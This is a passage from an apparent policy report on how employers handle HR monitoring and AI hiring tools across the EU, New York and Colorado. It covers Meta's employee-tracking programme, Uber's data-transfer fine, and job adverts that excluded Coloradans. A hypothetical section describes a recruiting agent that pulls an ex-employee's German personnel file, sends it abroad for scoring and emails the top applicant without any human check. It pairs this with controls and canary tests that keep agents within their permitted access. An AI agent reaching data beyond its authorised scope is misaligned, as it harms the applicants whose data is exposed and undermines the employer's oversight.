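Ireland's Data Protection Commission is Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU. Its spokesperson told Reuters only that Meta had said collecting European staff's data and recording what screens show were not the "primary purpose" of its mouse-click tracking tool. The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) reported on 1 June that the regulator had not opened a formal investigation. Much of the regulator's contact with technology companies is voluntary supervision, which its *Responsible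 Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) distinguishes from formal inquiries. Its exchange with Meta is therefore not evidence that it approved the tool.

On 2 June, after weeks of protest, Meta made some concessions. *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) reports that employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption. These controls didn't help a colleague in Dublin writing to someone in the US, because only the person using the American laptop could pause the recording, and the colleague presumably couldn't tell whether it was on.

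Three weeks later, on 22 June, Meta announced that it was pausing the programme because of a different failure. It had discovered on 18 June that people inside the company could open data they shouldn't have been able to see. A vice-president said Meta had dealt with the problem within four hours, but the first fix did not hold, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), which republishes a Reuters report, says the data had been accessible to all Meta staff and included private conversations and performance data.

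The exposure covered 45,000 database tables, according to an internal notice described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the programme had not been implemented to the standards in its privacy review. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. These reports do not establish that the exposed tables included messages from European staff, but the tables did contain conversations, and the tool captured messages from abroad.

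Some other claims about Meta's monitoring are less certain. One employee used an AI model to analyse the tool's log files and concluded that it also collected clipboard contents and the web addresses people visited, and stored them unencrypted. Paul and Sterling report that other employees replicated the analysis, while Meta called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate". In July a lawsuit in California alleged that Meta had used AI tools and monitoring data to choose whom to lay off, according to The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026). If the allegation is true and the data came from this programme, Meta broke its promise to use the data only for training.

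The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta had not cancelled it, but said participation would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). More than 1,800 employees had signed a petition to end it. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any models on the recordings, and no restart seems to have been made public since.

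Meta drew its boundary around devices, but a laptop in California that records its own screen also records whatever a colleague in Munich sends to it. The example firm would have the same problem if it ran its keystroke module in New York with screenshots on. If a New York handler opened a claim that a Berlin handler had annotated, the recording would include the Berlin handler's notes, name and working times.

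It would help if the software recorded a conversation only when everyone in it works in a country where the firm may record them. But a forwarded email can include text from people who are no longer in the conversation, and a shared document can have authors in several countries. It would be safer to leave out email, chat and shared documents, or to record where people click without recording any text. Meta wanted to learn how people use menus, so it might have lost little by collecting less.

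None of the separation methods would have kept the programme's effects in the United States, even if the boundary had held perfectly. Carolan notes that Meta hopes to sell the resulting agents to other employers, so recordings of staff in California could end up changing jobs in Munich.

### Uber's transfers of drivers' data

Uber separated its operations in different countries mainly by contract. Drivers in Europe sign up with a Dutch company, Uber B.V., but Uber's systems run on its American parent's servers in the United States. In July 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the two companies €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. The case began with a complaint from a French human-rights group on behalf of 172 drivers. Uber does not treat its drivers as employees, but the GDPR still protects them.

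The decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), describes two flows of data. When drivers typed their details into the app in Paris or Amsterdam, the data went directly to the American servers. Depending on the country, it included identity documents, taxi licences, and criminal and health records. When drivers used their privacy rights to request a copy of their data through the app, the request also went to the American servers, and the parent company then supplied the data the Dutch company needed to answer.

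The infringement ran from 6 August 2021 to 21 November 2023, according to *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that had passed on the complaint. The start date is also the date of a data-sharing agreement between the two Uber companies, which had stopped using the Commission's standard contract clauses. The infringement ended when Uber joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets certified American companies receive European data.

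Uber argued that the transfer rules did not apply because the GDPR already applied directly to the American parent. It also argued that there was no transfer because the drivers had sent their data to the parent themselves. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the authority rejected both arguments. It also rejected Uber's reliance on exceptions for transfers that a contract makes necessary, because those exceptions cover only incidental transfers. Uber's challenge to the fine was still pending in August 2026, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint. That month the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million in a separate case about automated decisions on drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed against that fine too.

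The authority fined Uber for sending data without a safeguard, not for having central servers. Uber could keep its servers where they were once it had joined the framework. The example firm likewise doesn't need a German copy of its ranking tool, which runs in Virginia, as long as a valid safeguard covers the transfer. But it needs someone to check that the safeguard still applies under each new contract. It also needs a fallback, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down the framework's predecessor in 2020. A firm with a separate database in Frankfurt would have less to rebuild if the court struck down the current framework too.

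### A recruiting agent that crosses borders

In the Meta and Uber cases, people had designed the flow of data in advance, and a careful reviewer could have mapped it. An AI agent chooses its steps while it works, so the flow can differ from one task to the next.

Suppose a recruiter at the example firm's Manhattan office has 60 applicants for a team leader's post. The recruiter asks an agent to check whether the firm already knows any of them, score all 60 and invite the best one to an interview. One applicant, who now lives in Queens, worked for the Berlin office until 2024. The agent finds the old personnel file in the German database, sends its contents with the CV to the scoring tool in Virginia, and emails the applicant an invitation, completing the whole task in four minutes.

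| Step | Rules that apply | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search the German database | GDPR; any works agreement on who may see ratings | The German subsidiary collected the ratings to manage a job in Berlin, and the American company is now using them to hire in New York |
| Send the file to the United States | GDPR rules on transfers | The firm's safeguard may cover its HR vendor but not the company that supplies the agent |
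| Score 60 applicants | Local Law 144 audit; from January 2027, Colorado's duties for any applicant who lives there | The auditor tested the tool on CVs, without German performance ratings |
| Email the applicant in Queens | Local Law 144 notice; for the 59 who hear nothing, discrimination law and Colorado's explanation where it applies | Unless the job advert carried the notice, the firm should have given it ten business days before scoring |

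The GDPR still protects the file of an applicant who has left Germany, because the German subsidiary holds it. Companies in the same group get no general permission to share personnel files, so transferring the file to the American company needs its own legal basis as well as a safeguard. If the safeguard is the standard contractual clauses, the American company also takes on contractual duties, including limits on fully automated decisions based on data from Berlin.

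The table shows the transfer at the second step, but it may happen earlier. An agent sends each search result to its AI model to decide what to do next, and that model may be on servers anywhere the supplier has them. If those servers are in the United States, the personnel file leaves Germany as soon as the agent reads it, so a check placed just before the scoring tool would come too late to prevent the transfer.

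New York's audit law is also harder to avoid with an agent. Many employers consider their tools exempt because recruiters weigh the score against other evidence. Here the agent invited the highest scorer without a recruiter weighing other evidence, so the score was the only factor. The firm could make the agent stop and show the recruiter all 60 applications before it emails anyone, but that would help only if the recruiter reads them.

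From December 2027, the EU AI Act could also apply if the agent writes the new score into the Berlin file and a manager there later uses it to decide whether to rehire the person.

### Controls on agents

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to search a database, calculate a score or send an email. A firm can place a program between the agent and its tools to check whose data each call involves, which job it is for and where the result will go. The program then allows the call, refuses it or removes part of the result. In the example, the search of the German database could return only a message that a record exists and that the recruiter should contact HR in Berlin.

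The check has to run outside the AI model. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to use German data works only if the model recognises German data and follows the instruction every time. A program that refuses the call avoids both problems, but it needs accurate records of where people live and work. It should therefore refuse when the location is missing, although this will annoy recruiters with legitimate tasks.

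The agent should also work with the permissions of the person who gave it the task. If it has its own account with access to every country's records, a recruiter in Manila can use it to reach files they couldn't open directly.

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. A note that the Queens applicant was often ill in Berlin could influence an answer to a different recruiter three months later, when the original file may be gone and nobody remembers where the note came from. The GDPR gives health data like this special protection. The simplest safeguard is to delete the notes at the end of each task. If the firm wants the agent to keep them, it can store each country's notes separately and block the agent from reading one country's notes during a task for another.

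Logs let the firm reconstruct what happened. Each entry should record the tool call, the people whose data it touched, the countries whose laws cover them, and the result of the check. Sorting entries by jurisdiction lets the firm keep Colorado entries for three years and delete German ones sooner. But the log also records what the recruiter asked the agent to do, so in Germany the works council will probably have a say over it.

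Small error rates matter more with agents because agents make so many calls. Suppose the checking program wrongly allows one call in 1,000, a typical task needs 30 calls, and the firm runs 5,000 tasks a year. About 3% of tasks, or roughly 148 a year, would include at least one wrongly allowed call. A recruiter with the same error rate would make far fewer mistakes, because a person doing this work by hand would rarely open 30 systems for one applicant.

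It is hard to know how many employers use these controls on agents, because firms don't normally publish such settings. Outsiders learned about Meta's and Uber's systems only after leaks and a complaint. Firms commonly separate simpler software by place, as websites do with cookie banners and Accenture does with its tracking of AI use. Those cases need one decision per page or person, whereas an agent needs a new decision at every step. An employer buying an agent should ask the supplier to demonstrate a refused call and show the log entry it produced.

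### Testing the boundary

An employer can test whether its versions stay separate by submitting an invented applicant's CV for equivalent jobs in Berlin, Manhattan, Denver and Bangalore, changing only the address, and comparing the results. If the firm has turned ranking off in Berlin, the system should hold no score for the Berlin application, even in fields that recruiters can't see. The Denver applicant should receive Colorado's notice, and the Bangalore applicant's file should contain the full product's output.

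The scores are worth comparing too. If the firm believes it runs the same model in Manhattan and Bangalore, identical CVs should get nearly identical scores. A gap may be innocent, for example if the model compares applicants with past hires in each country. It may also mean that one office missed an update or that the model is using the address.

If the separation fails for one application in 100, a trial with 20 test applicants has an 82% chance of missing the problem. The firm would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. It should also include awkward cases, such as an applicant who switches from the Newark vacancy to the Manhattan one halfway through. Afterwards it must remove the test applicants from its records so that they don't distort the data for the New York audit.

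A better test for copied data is to plant a made-up phrase. Someone in Berlin puts a nonsense product name into a chat message to New York and into the personnel file of an invented employee. A week later, the firm searches for the name in head office's reports, the vendor's storage and any training data. At Meta, sending one such message from Dublin to California and then searching the recordings would probably have exposed the problem in the first week.

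Searching for exact words won't catch an agent that paraphrases, so the firm could instead give the invented employee an unusual fact, such as a diploma in beekeeping. A recruiter in Manila then asks the agent which of the firm's staff know about bees. If the agent names the invented German employee, German data is reaching Manila through the agent's memory or its access, which the firm thought it had prevented.

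The firm should also ask a junior employee with an ordinary account to try to open monitoring data from another country, since finding the exposure at Meta took no special skill. It could also request deletion of the invented German's data and search for the phrase again a month later. In Germany, the firm should tell the works council about the tests beforehand and could involve it in designing them, because the tests may reveal how individual recruiters work. The firm needs to repeat the tests after every vendor update and every repair, even when the IT department considers the repair finished.

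## Moving work, applicants or contracts out of a law's reach

A firm can try to avoid the constant testing needed to keep versions apart by making sure the strict version covers nobody. It can relocate the job, refuse applicants who live under the strict law, send the decision or the data processing to an office abroad, or change which company holds the worker's contract. Only the first moves a job, though people often call all four relocation. A firm that confuses them can pay for a move that leaves its legal duties unchanged.

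### Which moves escape which laws

The table applies each law's territorial scope to the four moves. The AI Act column describes the duties that start in December 2027.

| Move | GDPR | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 | Senate Bill 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate a job from Berlin, Manhattan or Denver to Manila | Escapes, unless an EU office still hires or rates the new worker | Escapes, unless someone in the EU uses the output | Escapes, unless an employment agency in the city uses the tool | Escapes for the new worker |
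| Refuse applicants from the strict place | No escape if an EU office does the hiring | Hardly any effect, since residence isn't the test | Ends the notice duty but not the audit | Escapes for jobs outside Colorado, but not for jobs in the state |
| Make the decision or process the data abroad | Escapes only for staff outside the EU | Escapes only for staff outside the EU | No escape | No escape |
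| Change the company that holds the contract | Rarely escapes for people in the EU, sometimes for people elsewhere | The same | No escape | No escape, unless the worker becomes a genuine contractor |

Relocating the job works best, but the move can itself trigger duties under the law. If the example firm closes a Denver team in 2027 and uses productivity scores to choose which handlers to keep, it must give those it lets go an explanation and an opportunity for human review. In Germany, a firm with more than 20 employees must negotiate with the works council before closing a site, and a conciliation board can impose severance pay.

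Moving a decision abroad does not reduce the rights of applicants in Berlin. It removes GDPR protection only from staff outside the EU whom an EU office has been rating, such as the 300 Manila handlers with team leaders in Berlin. If the firm had five people in Manila do the rating instead, the GDPR would stop covering new ratings, although it would still cover the old ones in the German subsidiary's files. The handlers would lose rights even though their desks and contracts stayed the same. Nobody seems to have counted how often firms do this, and from outside it would look like an ordinary reorganisation.

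Signing a contract with a subsidiary elsewhere changes little for staff who keep working where the rules are strict. A Berlin handler who signs with the Philippine subsidiary still works in Berlin, and the firm still uses the system's output there. Contractor status matters more in the United States, because Senate Bill 26-189 excludes genuine contractors. Local Law 144 refers to candidates for employment and to employees, so it probably excludes freelancers too.

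### Job adverts that excluded Coloradans

The best-documented case of employers refusing applicants because of a law involves a pay law, not an AI law. Since 1 January 2021, Colorado's Equal Pay for Equal Work Act has required any employer with staff in the state to include pay and benefits in its job adverts. The state's first rules exempted jobs performed entirely outside Colorado. According to SHRM, this led some employers to bar Coloradans from remote jobs to qualify for the exemption. The Colorado Sun (2021) found that the property firm CBRE, which has offices in the state, had advertised for a fund controller who could work remotely anywhere in the country "except the State of Colorado".

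Aaron Batilo, a Colorado software engineer, built a website where people could report such adverts. On 24 June 2021 it listed 193 adverts from 98 companies. A few weeks later, Davis's *Nearly 300 jobs not open to Colorado remote workers* reported 292 jobs at nearly 120 companies. Both figures were minimums, because the site depended on what users submitted. Colorado's labour department hired a temporary worker to search the internet and found between 900 and 1,000 adverts at the peak, department official Scott Moss told CBS News in *Coloradans no longer excluded from job listings*.

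Even 1,000 adverts were a small part of the market. The department also checked a sample of remote adverts, just over 200 according to the National Law Review, and found that under 1% excluded Coloradans. One or two adverts in a sample that size could mean a true share from almost zero to about 3%, so the check rules out a mass boycott but doesn't measure the practice precisely.

In a letter to employers dated 21 July 2021, the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Notice Regarding Labor Law Compliance* (2021), Moss rejected the legal theory behind the adverts. He accepted that the law did not cover a job at a Phoenix shop, but wrote that it did cover a remote job that someone could do from anywhere. Refusing to hire Coloradans for such a job, he argued, was a preference among applicants and did not change where the work could be done. An employer with even one worker in Colorado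 therefore had to disclose the pay for a remote job, whether or not it would hire another Coloradan. Moss included a model disclosure of two numbers and four words, and warned of fines of $500 to $10,000 per violation.

Moss told CBS News that the adverts then vanished. In February 2023 Moss gave The Colorado Sun (2023) a more cautious figure of about a 90% fall, which would leave roughly 100 adverts if the starting point was the peak. Aspen Tech Labs, a recruitment-data firm, was still finding some that month but couldn't count them because employers worded the exclusion in so many ways. By then other places had copied the law, New York City from November 2022 and California and Washington State from January 2023, so an employer determined to hide its pay would have had to exclude far more people. But Moss described a steady fall through 2022, mostly before those laws began, so enforcement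 is the likelier cause.

Few employers explained themselves. CBRE declined to comment. Galvanize, a Denver training company, called its wording a mistake and said the job was in Boston. Travis Good, who runs a cybersecurity company in the Colorado mountains, said the firms Good had spoken to were avoiding the law because they feared penalties for getting it wrong, not because they disagreed with its aims. Employers could react the same way to an unclear AI law. The alcohol delivery company Drizly instead ran one advert for Coloradans and another for everyone else, according to the Washington Examiner's *Companies avoid hiring remote workers from Colorado*.

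Under the regulator's theory, the only practical way for a firm to avoid the law was to have no staff in Colorado. Hiring its first Coloradan would make it subject to the law. Moss acknowledged that an out-of-state employer might hesitate to keep a single Colorado worker if it then had to tell that person about 1,000 openings. Counts of job adverts can't capture the hires that firms avoided for this reason.

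### Whether Colorado lost jobs

Arnold, Quach and Taska (2025), in *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market*, looked for such losses by comparing adverts in Colorado with adverts in other states before and after January 2021. They used data from more than 45,000 websites and followed the same employer, occupation and county from month to month. They detected no fall in the number of Colorado adverts. Their estimate rules out a drop larger than 0.025 adverts a month for each combination of employer, occupation and county, which is about 6% of the 2020 average of 0.4. Employment in Colorado rose by about 0.9% relative to other states.

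A smaller analysis by the research group Recruitonomics, reported by HR Dive, points the other way. It found that Colorado adverts on the job site Indeed fell by 8.2% relative to those in neighbouring Utah. The larger study deserves more weight, because a single state is a weak comparison. Anything that happened only in Utah would affect the result, and any job that employers moved from Colorado to Utah would be counted twice, as a loss in Colorado and a gain in Utah.

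The study by Arnold and colleagues can't settle what happened to remote jobs, because it dropped every advert that did not name a county, which probably removed many remote ones. If a firm in Texas listed a remote job under Dallas and barred Coloradans, the number of adverts in Colorado would not change, but Coloradans would lose a chance at the job. The study shows that the law did not noticeably shrink Colorado's labour market, but it did not measure how many Coloradans lost an opportunity.

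The share of Colorado adverts with pay information rose from about 35% before the law to nearly 70% later in 2021. Some of the other 30% were probably exempt or gave pay in a form the software missed, but many employers evidently didn't comply. Ignoring the law was far more common than excluding Coloradans. New York employers who objected to the bias audit had an even safer option, which was to declare their tools out of scope.

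### Using the same exclusion against the AI law

Refusing applicants from Colorado would work better against the state's AI law, Senate Bill 26-189, than it did against its pay law. The pay law covers job adverts from any employer with Colorado staff, so refusing applicants from the state did not exempt an employer. Coverage under the AI law depends mainly on where the applicant lives, so a firm that took no applications from Colorado for a remote job would have no Colorado applicants to notify. Refusing them would not help with a job in Colorado, because the law also covers people from elsewhere who compete for an opportunity in the state.

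Excluding Colorado residents could itself trigger the state's law. Suppose a Denver resident applies despite the advert, and the recruiting software rejects the application because of the address. The law's definition of the technology it regulates includes software that processes personal data and produces a classification used to make a decision about someone, and an address filter seems to fit. The filter predicts nothing, so an exception for narrow procedural functions might cover it, but the exception's wording is ambiguous. If the exception doesn't apply, the firm must give the applicant notice, an explanation and perhaps a human review.

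### Facebook's change of contract

Until 2018, everyone who used Facebook outside the United States and Canada had an agreement with Facebook Ireland, which put them under European law. That April, Facebook confirmed that it would move its 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its American company the following month, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*. The change removed roughly four fifths of Facebook Ireland's users, leaving about 370 million Europeans. LinkedIn made a similar change on 8 May.

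Facebook said it applied the same privacy protections everywhere and had made the change because EU law required specific wording in privacy notices, including terms that don't exist in American law. But the technology researcher Michael Veale pointed out that the users lost the right to complain to Ireland's regulator or sue in the Irish courts. He also expected Facebook to have more freedom with data such as browsing history, which American law protects less. Having fewer people under the GDPR also reduced the company's exposure to the new, larger fines.

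A new contract doesn't by itself end the GDPR's coverage. The work of Facebook's Irish staff could still have brought some users elsewhere under the regulation, but that was harder to argue without the old contract.

An employer would take longer to make the same move, because changing an employment contract normally requires the worker's signature, whereas Facebook changed 1.5 billion agreements by publishing new terms. Multinationals also tend to employ people through local subsidiaries, so they have fewer contracts to move. The multinationals most able to copy Facebook are those whose European company directly employs or engages people abroad, such as remote freelancers who signed with a Dublin office.

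### Call centres and content moderation

Outsourcing moves much work to places with looser monitoring rules, often without anyone choosing the place for that reason. Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres for other firms, is a clear example. In August 2021 NBC News reported that the company was pressing home workers in Colombia to accept a contract that allowed AI-powered cameras in their homes and the storage of data about family members, including children. The workers served clients such as Apple, Amazon and Uber. Earlier that year, Teleperformance had told the Guardian that it did not plan to use webcam scanning on its British staff.

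Those accounts show the same company proposing different monitoring in different countries, but not that it placed work in Colombia to use cameras there. Wages much lower than American ones and working hours shared with the United States are enough to explain the location. The country's looser rules let the company make a request that it could hardly have made of home workers in Germany, where employees' consent carries little legal weight.

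Meta has used outside companies in Africa to employ the moderators who remove violent and abusive posts from its social networks. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator in Nairobi, sued Meta and its contractor Sama over pay and working conditions. About 185 moderators brought a second case in 2023, after Sama stopped doing the work and made them redundant. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators. The employment court disagreed, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal upheld that court's jurisdiction in both cases. In an interim ruling in the second case, a judge treated Meta as the moderators' main employer, partly because they worked inside Meta's systems.

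These rulings decided only who could face a trial. They matter to employers because Meta could be taken to court even though a contractor paid the moderators. If a client controlled an HR AI system that ranked a contractor's workers, those workers would have a similar argument for taking the client to court.

In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that moderators were working on Meta's content in Accra, Ghana, for another contractor, Majorel, and that lawyers were preparing claims there too. Wages explain this move less easily than a move from Munich to Manila, since Nairobi and Accra are both cheap places to hire. The timing suggests that lawsuits played a part, but Meta also changed contractors, and each contractor has its own reasons for choosing a site. If legal pressure was decisive, it came from general labour and health claims, not from rules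 on AI.

Moderators have also found that European law can still apply when work moves abroad. Okinyi and Oyange (2026), both of the African Content Moderators Union, describe using the GDPR to investigate outsourcing companies in Kenya and Nigeria. The moderators obtained employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that the companies had never given them. Teleperformance is headquartered in Paris, and Majorel was headquartered in Luxembourg before Teleperformance bought it in 2023. If an EU office helps manage the African staff, the GDPR's first test can cover their data. Okinyi and Oyange are campaigners as well as researchers, but contracts supplied by the companies are good evidence regardless of who requested them.

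### Freelancers on Scale AI's platform

A company can also use European labour without a European employer. Outlier, for example, the Scale AI platform accused of running tracking pixels, has more than 900,000 freelancers worldwide and pays them by the task. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announced the five complaints on behalf of individual workers in Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands.

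According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work and that the platform records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a group that studies digital labour, were able to turn the recorded file into a video of a whole work session. The workers also object to repeated face checks and say Scale AI never answered their requests for their data. The company told The Register that the claims are unfounded, that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

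Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, and its privacy policy for its own personnel excludes people who do tasks as contractors of a separate company, Smart Ecosystem, Inc., and refers them to other policies. Neither fact is likely to defeat the complaints, because recording keystrokes in Vienna looks like a plain case of the monitoring that brings a foreign company under the GDPR.

Rijo explains that Scale AI faces four national authorities at once because it has no European base, whereas a company with a main establishment in the EU normally deals with one lead regulator. Having no base there may also help Scale AI, since a regulator would probably find it harder to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe. The complaints will test how much it helps. Nothing in them suggests that Scale AI stayed out of the EU to avoid its rules, and an American company may never have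 needed an office there.

Wages again largely explain where this work happens. Outlier and similar companies recruit worldwide and pay according to local custom. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts, which let people elsewhere earn European rates. This trade gives Scale AI a legitimate reason for identity checks, though not necessarily for checks as frequent as the workers describe. It also undermines any compliance system that relies on the account's stated country, because the person using an Italian account may be in Nairobi.

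Some data labelling is moving to places with stricter laws. AFP reports that most data labellers live in low-wage countries, but that the sector is growing in the United States and Europe, where pay is much higher, because developing AI models takes people with specialist knowledge. A company that needs Austrian physicists, for example, has to accept the law where they live.

### How to tell that rules caused a move

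Places with cheap labour often have lax rules too, so where a firm moves work is weak evidence that it did so to avoid a law. The timing of the move, a comparison with jobs the law does not affect, and the firm's own documents are better evidence.

A firm that moves because of a law is likely to move around the time the law takes effect or its start becomes certain. Facebook changed its contracts within weeks of the GDPR taking effect, and a change in wages doesn't explain that timing. Timing is less clear evidence when employers act early. A firm could have reacted to Colorado's AI law at any point since the first version passed in 2024. Delays to a law can also help show why a firm is moving. If a plan to move hiring out of Germany slowed down after the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for employers, the rules were probably part of the reason for the move, since the postponement did not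 lower German wages.

Comparison separates the law from everything else that happened that year. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers count adverts open to Coloradans in the years before and after January 2027:

| Adverts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, employer scores applicants with AI | 200 | 140 | −30% |
| Other states, employer scores applicants with AI | 400 | 340 | −15% |
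| Colorado, no AI scoring | 100 | 88 | −12% |
| Other states, no AI scoring | 300 | 288 | −4% |

The AI law might explain about 7 percentage points of the fall in the first row, or about 14 of the original 200 adverts. AI-scored jobs fell by 15% elsewhere too, which leaves 15 points specific to Colorado. Jobs without AI scoring also did worse in Colorado than elsewhere, by 8 points, perhaps because its economy slowed, and subtracting those leaves 7. Researchers would still need to check that employers hadn't stopped using AI in Colorado, which would shift adverts from the first row to the third without moving any jobs.

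Moves between places with similar wages, such as Denver and Salt Lake City, are more informative about the effect of rules than a move from Munich to Manila, which lower wages could explain.

Internal documents can reveal the motive. The business case for a relocation usually lists the expected savings, so an investigator can check whether the move would still have saved money without the lower compliance costs. But a company's statements and records may overstate or understate the role of regulation. The company may blame regulation in public to put pressure on lawmakers, while its lawyers advise managers not to mention it in writing. The Colorado adverts were unusual because employers published the exclusion themselves, although few gave the reason.

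### Whether AI rules will move jobs

No study has shown that rules on AI have caused employers to relocate jobs. The AI Act's duties for employers and Colorado's law have not taken effect, so it is too early to test them well, and most employers could avoid New York City's audit without moving anything. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, technology firms warned that Colorado's 2024 act would make companies avoid the state. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody can check the warning, but it may have helped to change the law.

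Ordinary compliance costs are too small to move many jobs. If each of the example firm's 400 claims handlers in Germany costs €48,000 a year there and would cost €13,000 in Manila, moving them would save €14 million a year in labour costs. The laxer rules would save another €15,200 a year, using the earlier invented gain of €38 per worker from lighter reviews and individual productivity scores. If severance averaged €14,000 each, or €5.6 million, the labour savings would cover it in about five months, while the savings from laxer rules alone would take about 368 years.

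Research on remote work supports this ordering of motives. *Who "Controls" Where Work Shall be Done?* (2025), a study of companies' rules on remote work, predicts that wage differences will increase interest in fully remote jobs, but finds that most remote-oriented companies still recruit within their own country. When firms hire across borders, the laws discussed here often still apply because of where the worker is or where the output is used, which removes much of the gain.

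AI agents could affect whether moving work is worthwhile by making jobs easier to split. An agent can translate a German insurance claim, extract the facts and pass one difficult question to a person in Manila. The firm could then move parts of many jobs without closing a team or paying severance. A German adjuster might lose a third of their tasks but keep the job, so the change would not appear in employment statistics.

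AI agents also raise the value of what a strict rule might block. Suppose an agent would let each German handler do 50% more work, so that the firm needed a third fewer handlers for the same claims. That would save €16,000 a year per current handler, or €6.4 million for the team. If a dispute with the works council delayed the agent for a year, the lost savings would exceed the cost of severance. This potential loss is the strongest reason to expect AI rules to affect where firms locate work. But it depends on the rules blocking a valuable tool, and German councils more often delay tools or attach conditions than block them permanently. A firm that moved 400 jobs to escape a one-year delay would also need a reason to think Manila would still be the better location in the second year.

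Any effect should appear first in recruitment, because a firm can easily exclude applicants. From January 2027, researchers could search remote job adverts for phrases such as "except Colorado" and record which of the employers use AI to score applicants. The pay law's history suggests that they should start in the first month and do the searching themselves, because the volunteers' website listed only a fraction of the adverts that the state's temporary worker found.

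## Deciding when to prepare for a law that may change

An employer can follow a strict law for all its staff, follow it only where it applies, or try to avoid it, but each plan depends on what the law will require when it takes effect. In 2026, EU and Colorado lawmakers changed two of the strictest sets of rules on HR AI systems weeks before the rules were due to apply to employers.

### How the EU's deadline moved

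The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on high-risk systems. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date for hiring and worker-management software to 2 December 2027. According to Angene (2026), in *The Digital AI Omnibus*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper, some countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the duties, and the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were behind schedule.

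The proposal could not take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it. On 28 April 2026, their negotiators failed to reach a deal, and the next day Angene advised employers to keep preparing for August. About a week later the negotiators reached a deal, which The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* described as unexpected. Parliament endorsed it on 16 June, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

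The Commission's proposal was a good guide to the new date for employers but not to every other deadline. It would have given providers until February 2027 to start watermarking AI-generated content, but the final law gave them only until 2 December 2026, according to *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a report from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Orrick also attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, so employers can watch progress on those standards for an early sign of whether the December 2027 date will hold.

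### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's governor signed the state's first AI act in May 2024. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, arguing among other things that it violated free speech. The federal government joined the suit on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

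On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower act that applies from 1 January 2027. The lawsuit can't have been the only reason for the change. Polis had released draft language for a replacement in March, before xAI sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

The lawsuit still affects the new act. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The order also bars investigations. It covers anything a firm does up to 14 days after the court decides on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's rules. If the attorney general's adoption of the rules on 19 November counts as final, the request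 is due by 17 December.

A firm that sends no notices in January may therefore never face action from the attorney general over that month. But the court could change the order, and rejected applicants can still sue for discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department will probably need new arguments, because the replacement law omits the duty of reasonable care that they attacked, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

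Businesses had asked for more time. The attorney general said the office would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, replied that such a statement doesn't bind anyone and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The act's start date is still 1 January.

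The table shows how much time employers had left at each point.

| Event | Date | Time left before the deadline then in force |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the EU delay | 19 November 2025 | 37 weeks |
| EU talks fail | 28 April 2026 | 14 weeks |
| EU negotiators agree | Early May 2026 | 12 weeks |
| EU delay comes into force | 27 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Court pauses enforcement in Colorado | 27 April 2026 | 9 weeks |
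| Colorado replaces its act | 14 May 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Colorado adopts detailed rules for the new act | 19 November 2026 | 6 weeks |

### What early preparation was still worth

Nobody seems to have counted how many employers prepared early for either law or what they spent. Colorado's 2024 act would have required employers to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact when they first used it and every year afterwards, and make disclosures about discrimination. In May, law firms told employers preparing for the act to redirect their plans. Proskauer and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* both recommend finding out which tools influence decisions, then preparing notices, records and a review process. An employer that had prepared for the old act would have done much of this already.

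| What an early employer had built | Needed in Colorado from January 2027? | Use elsewhere |
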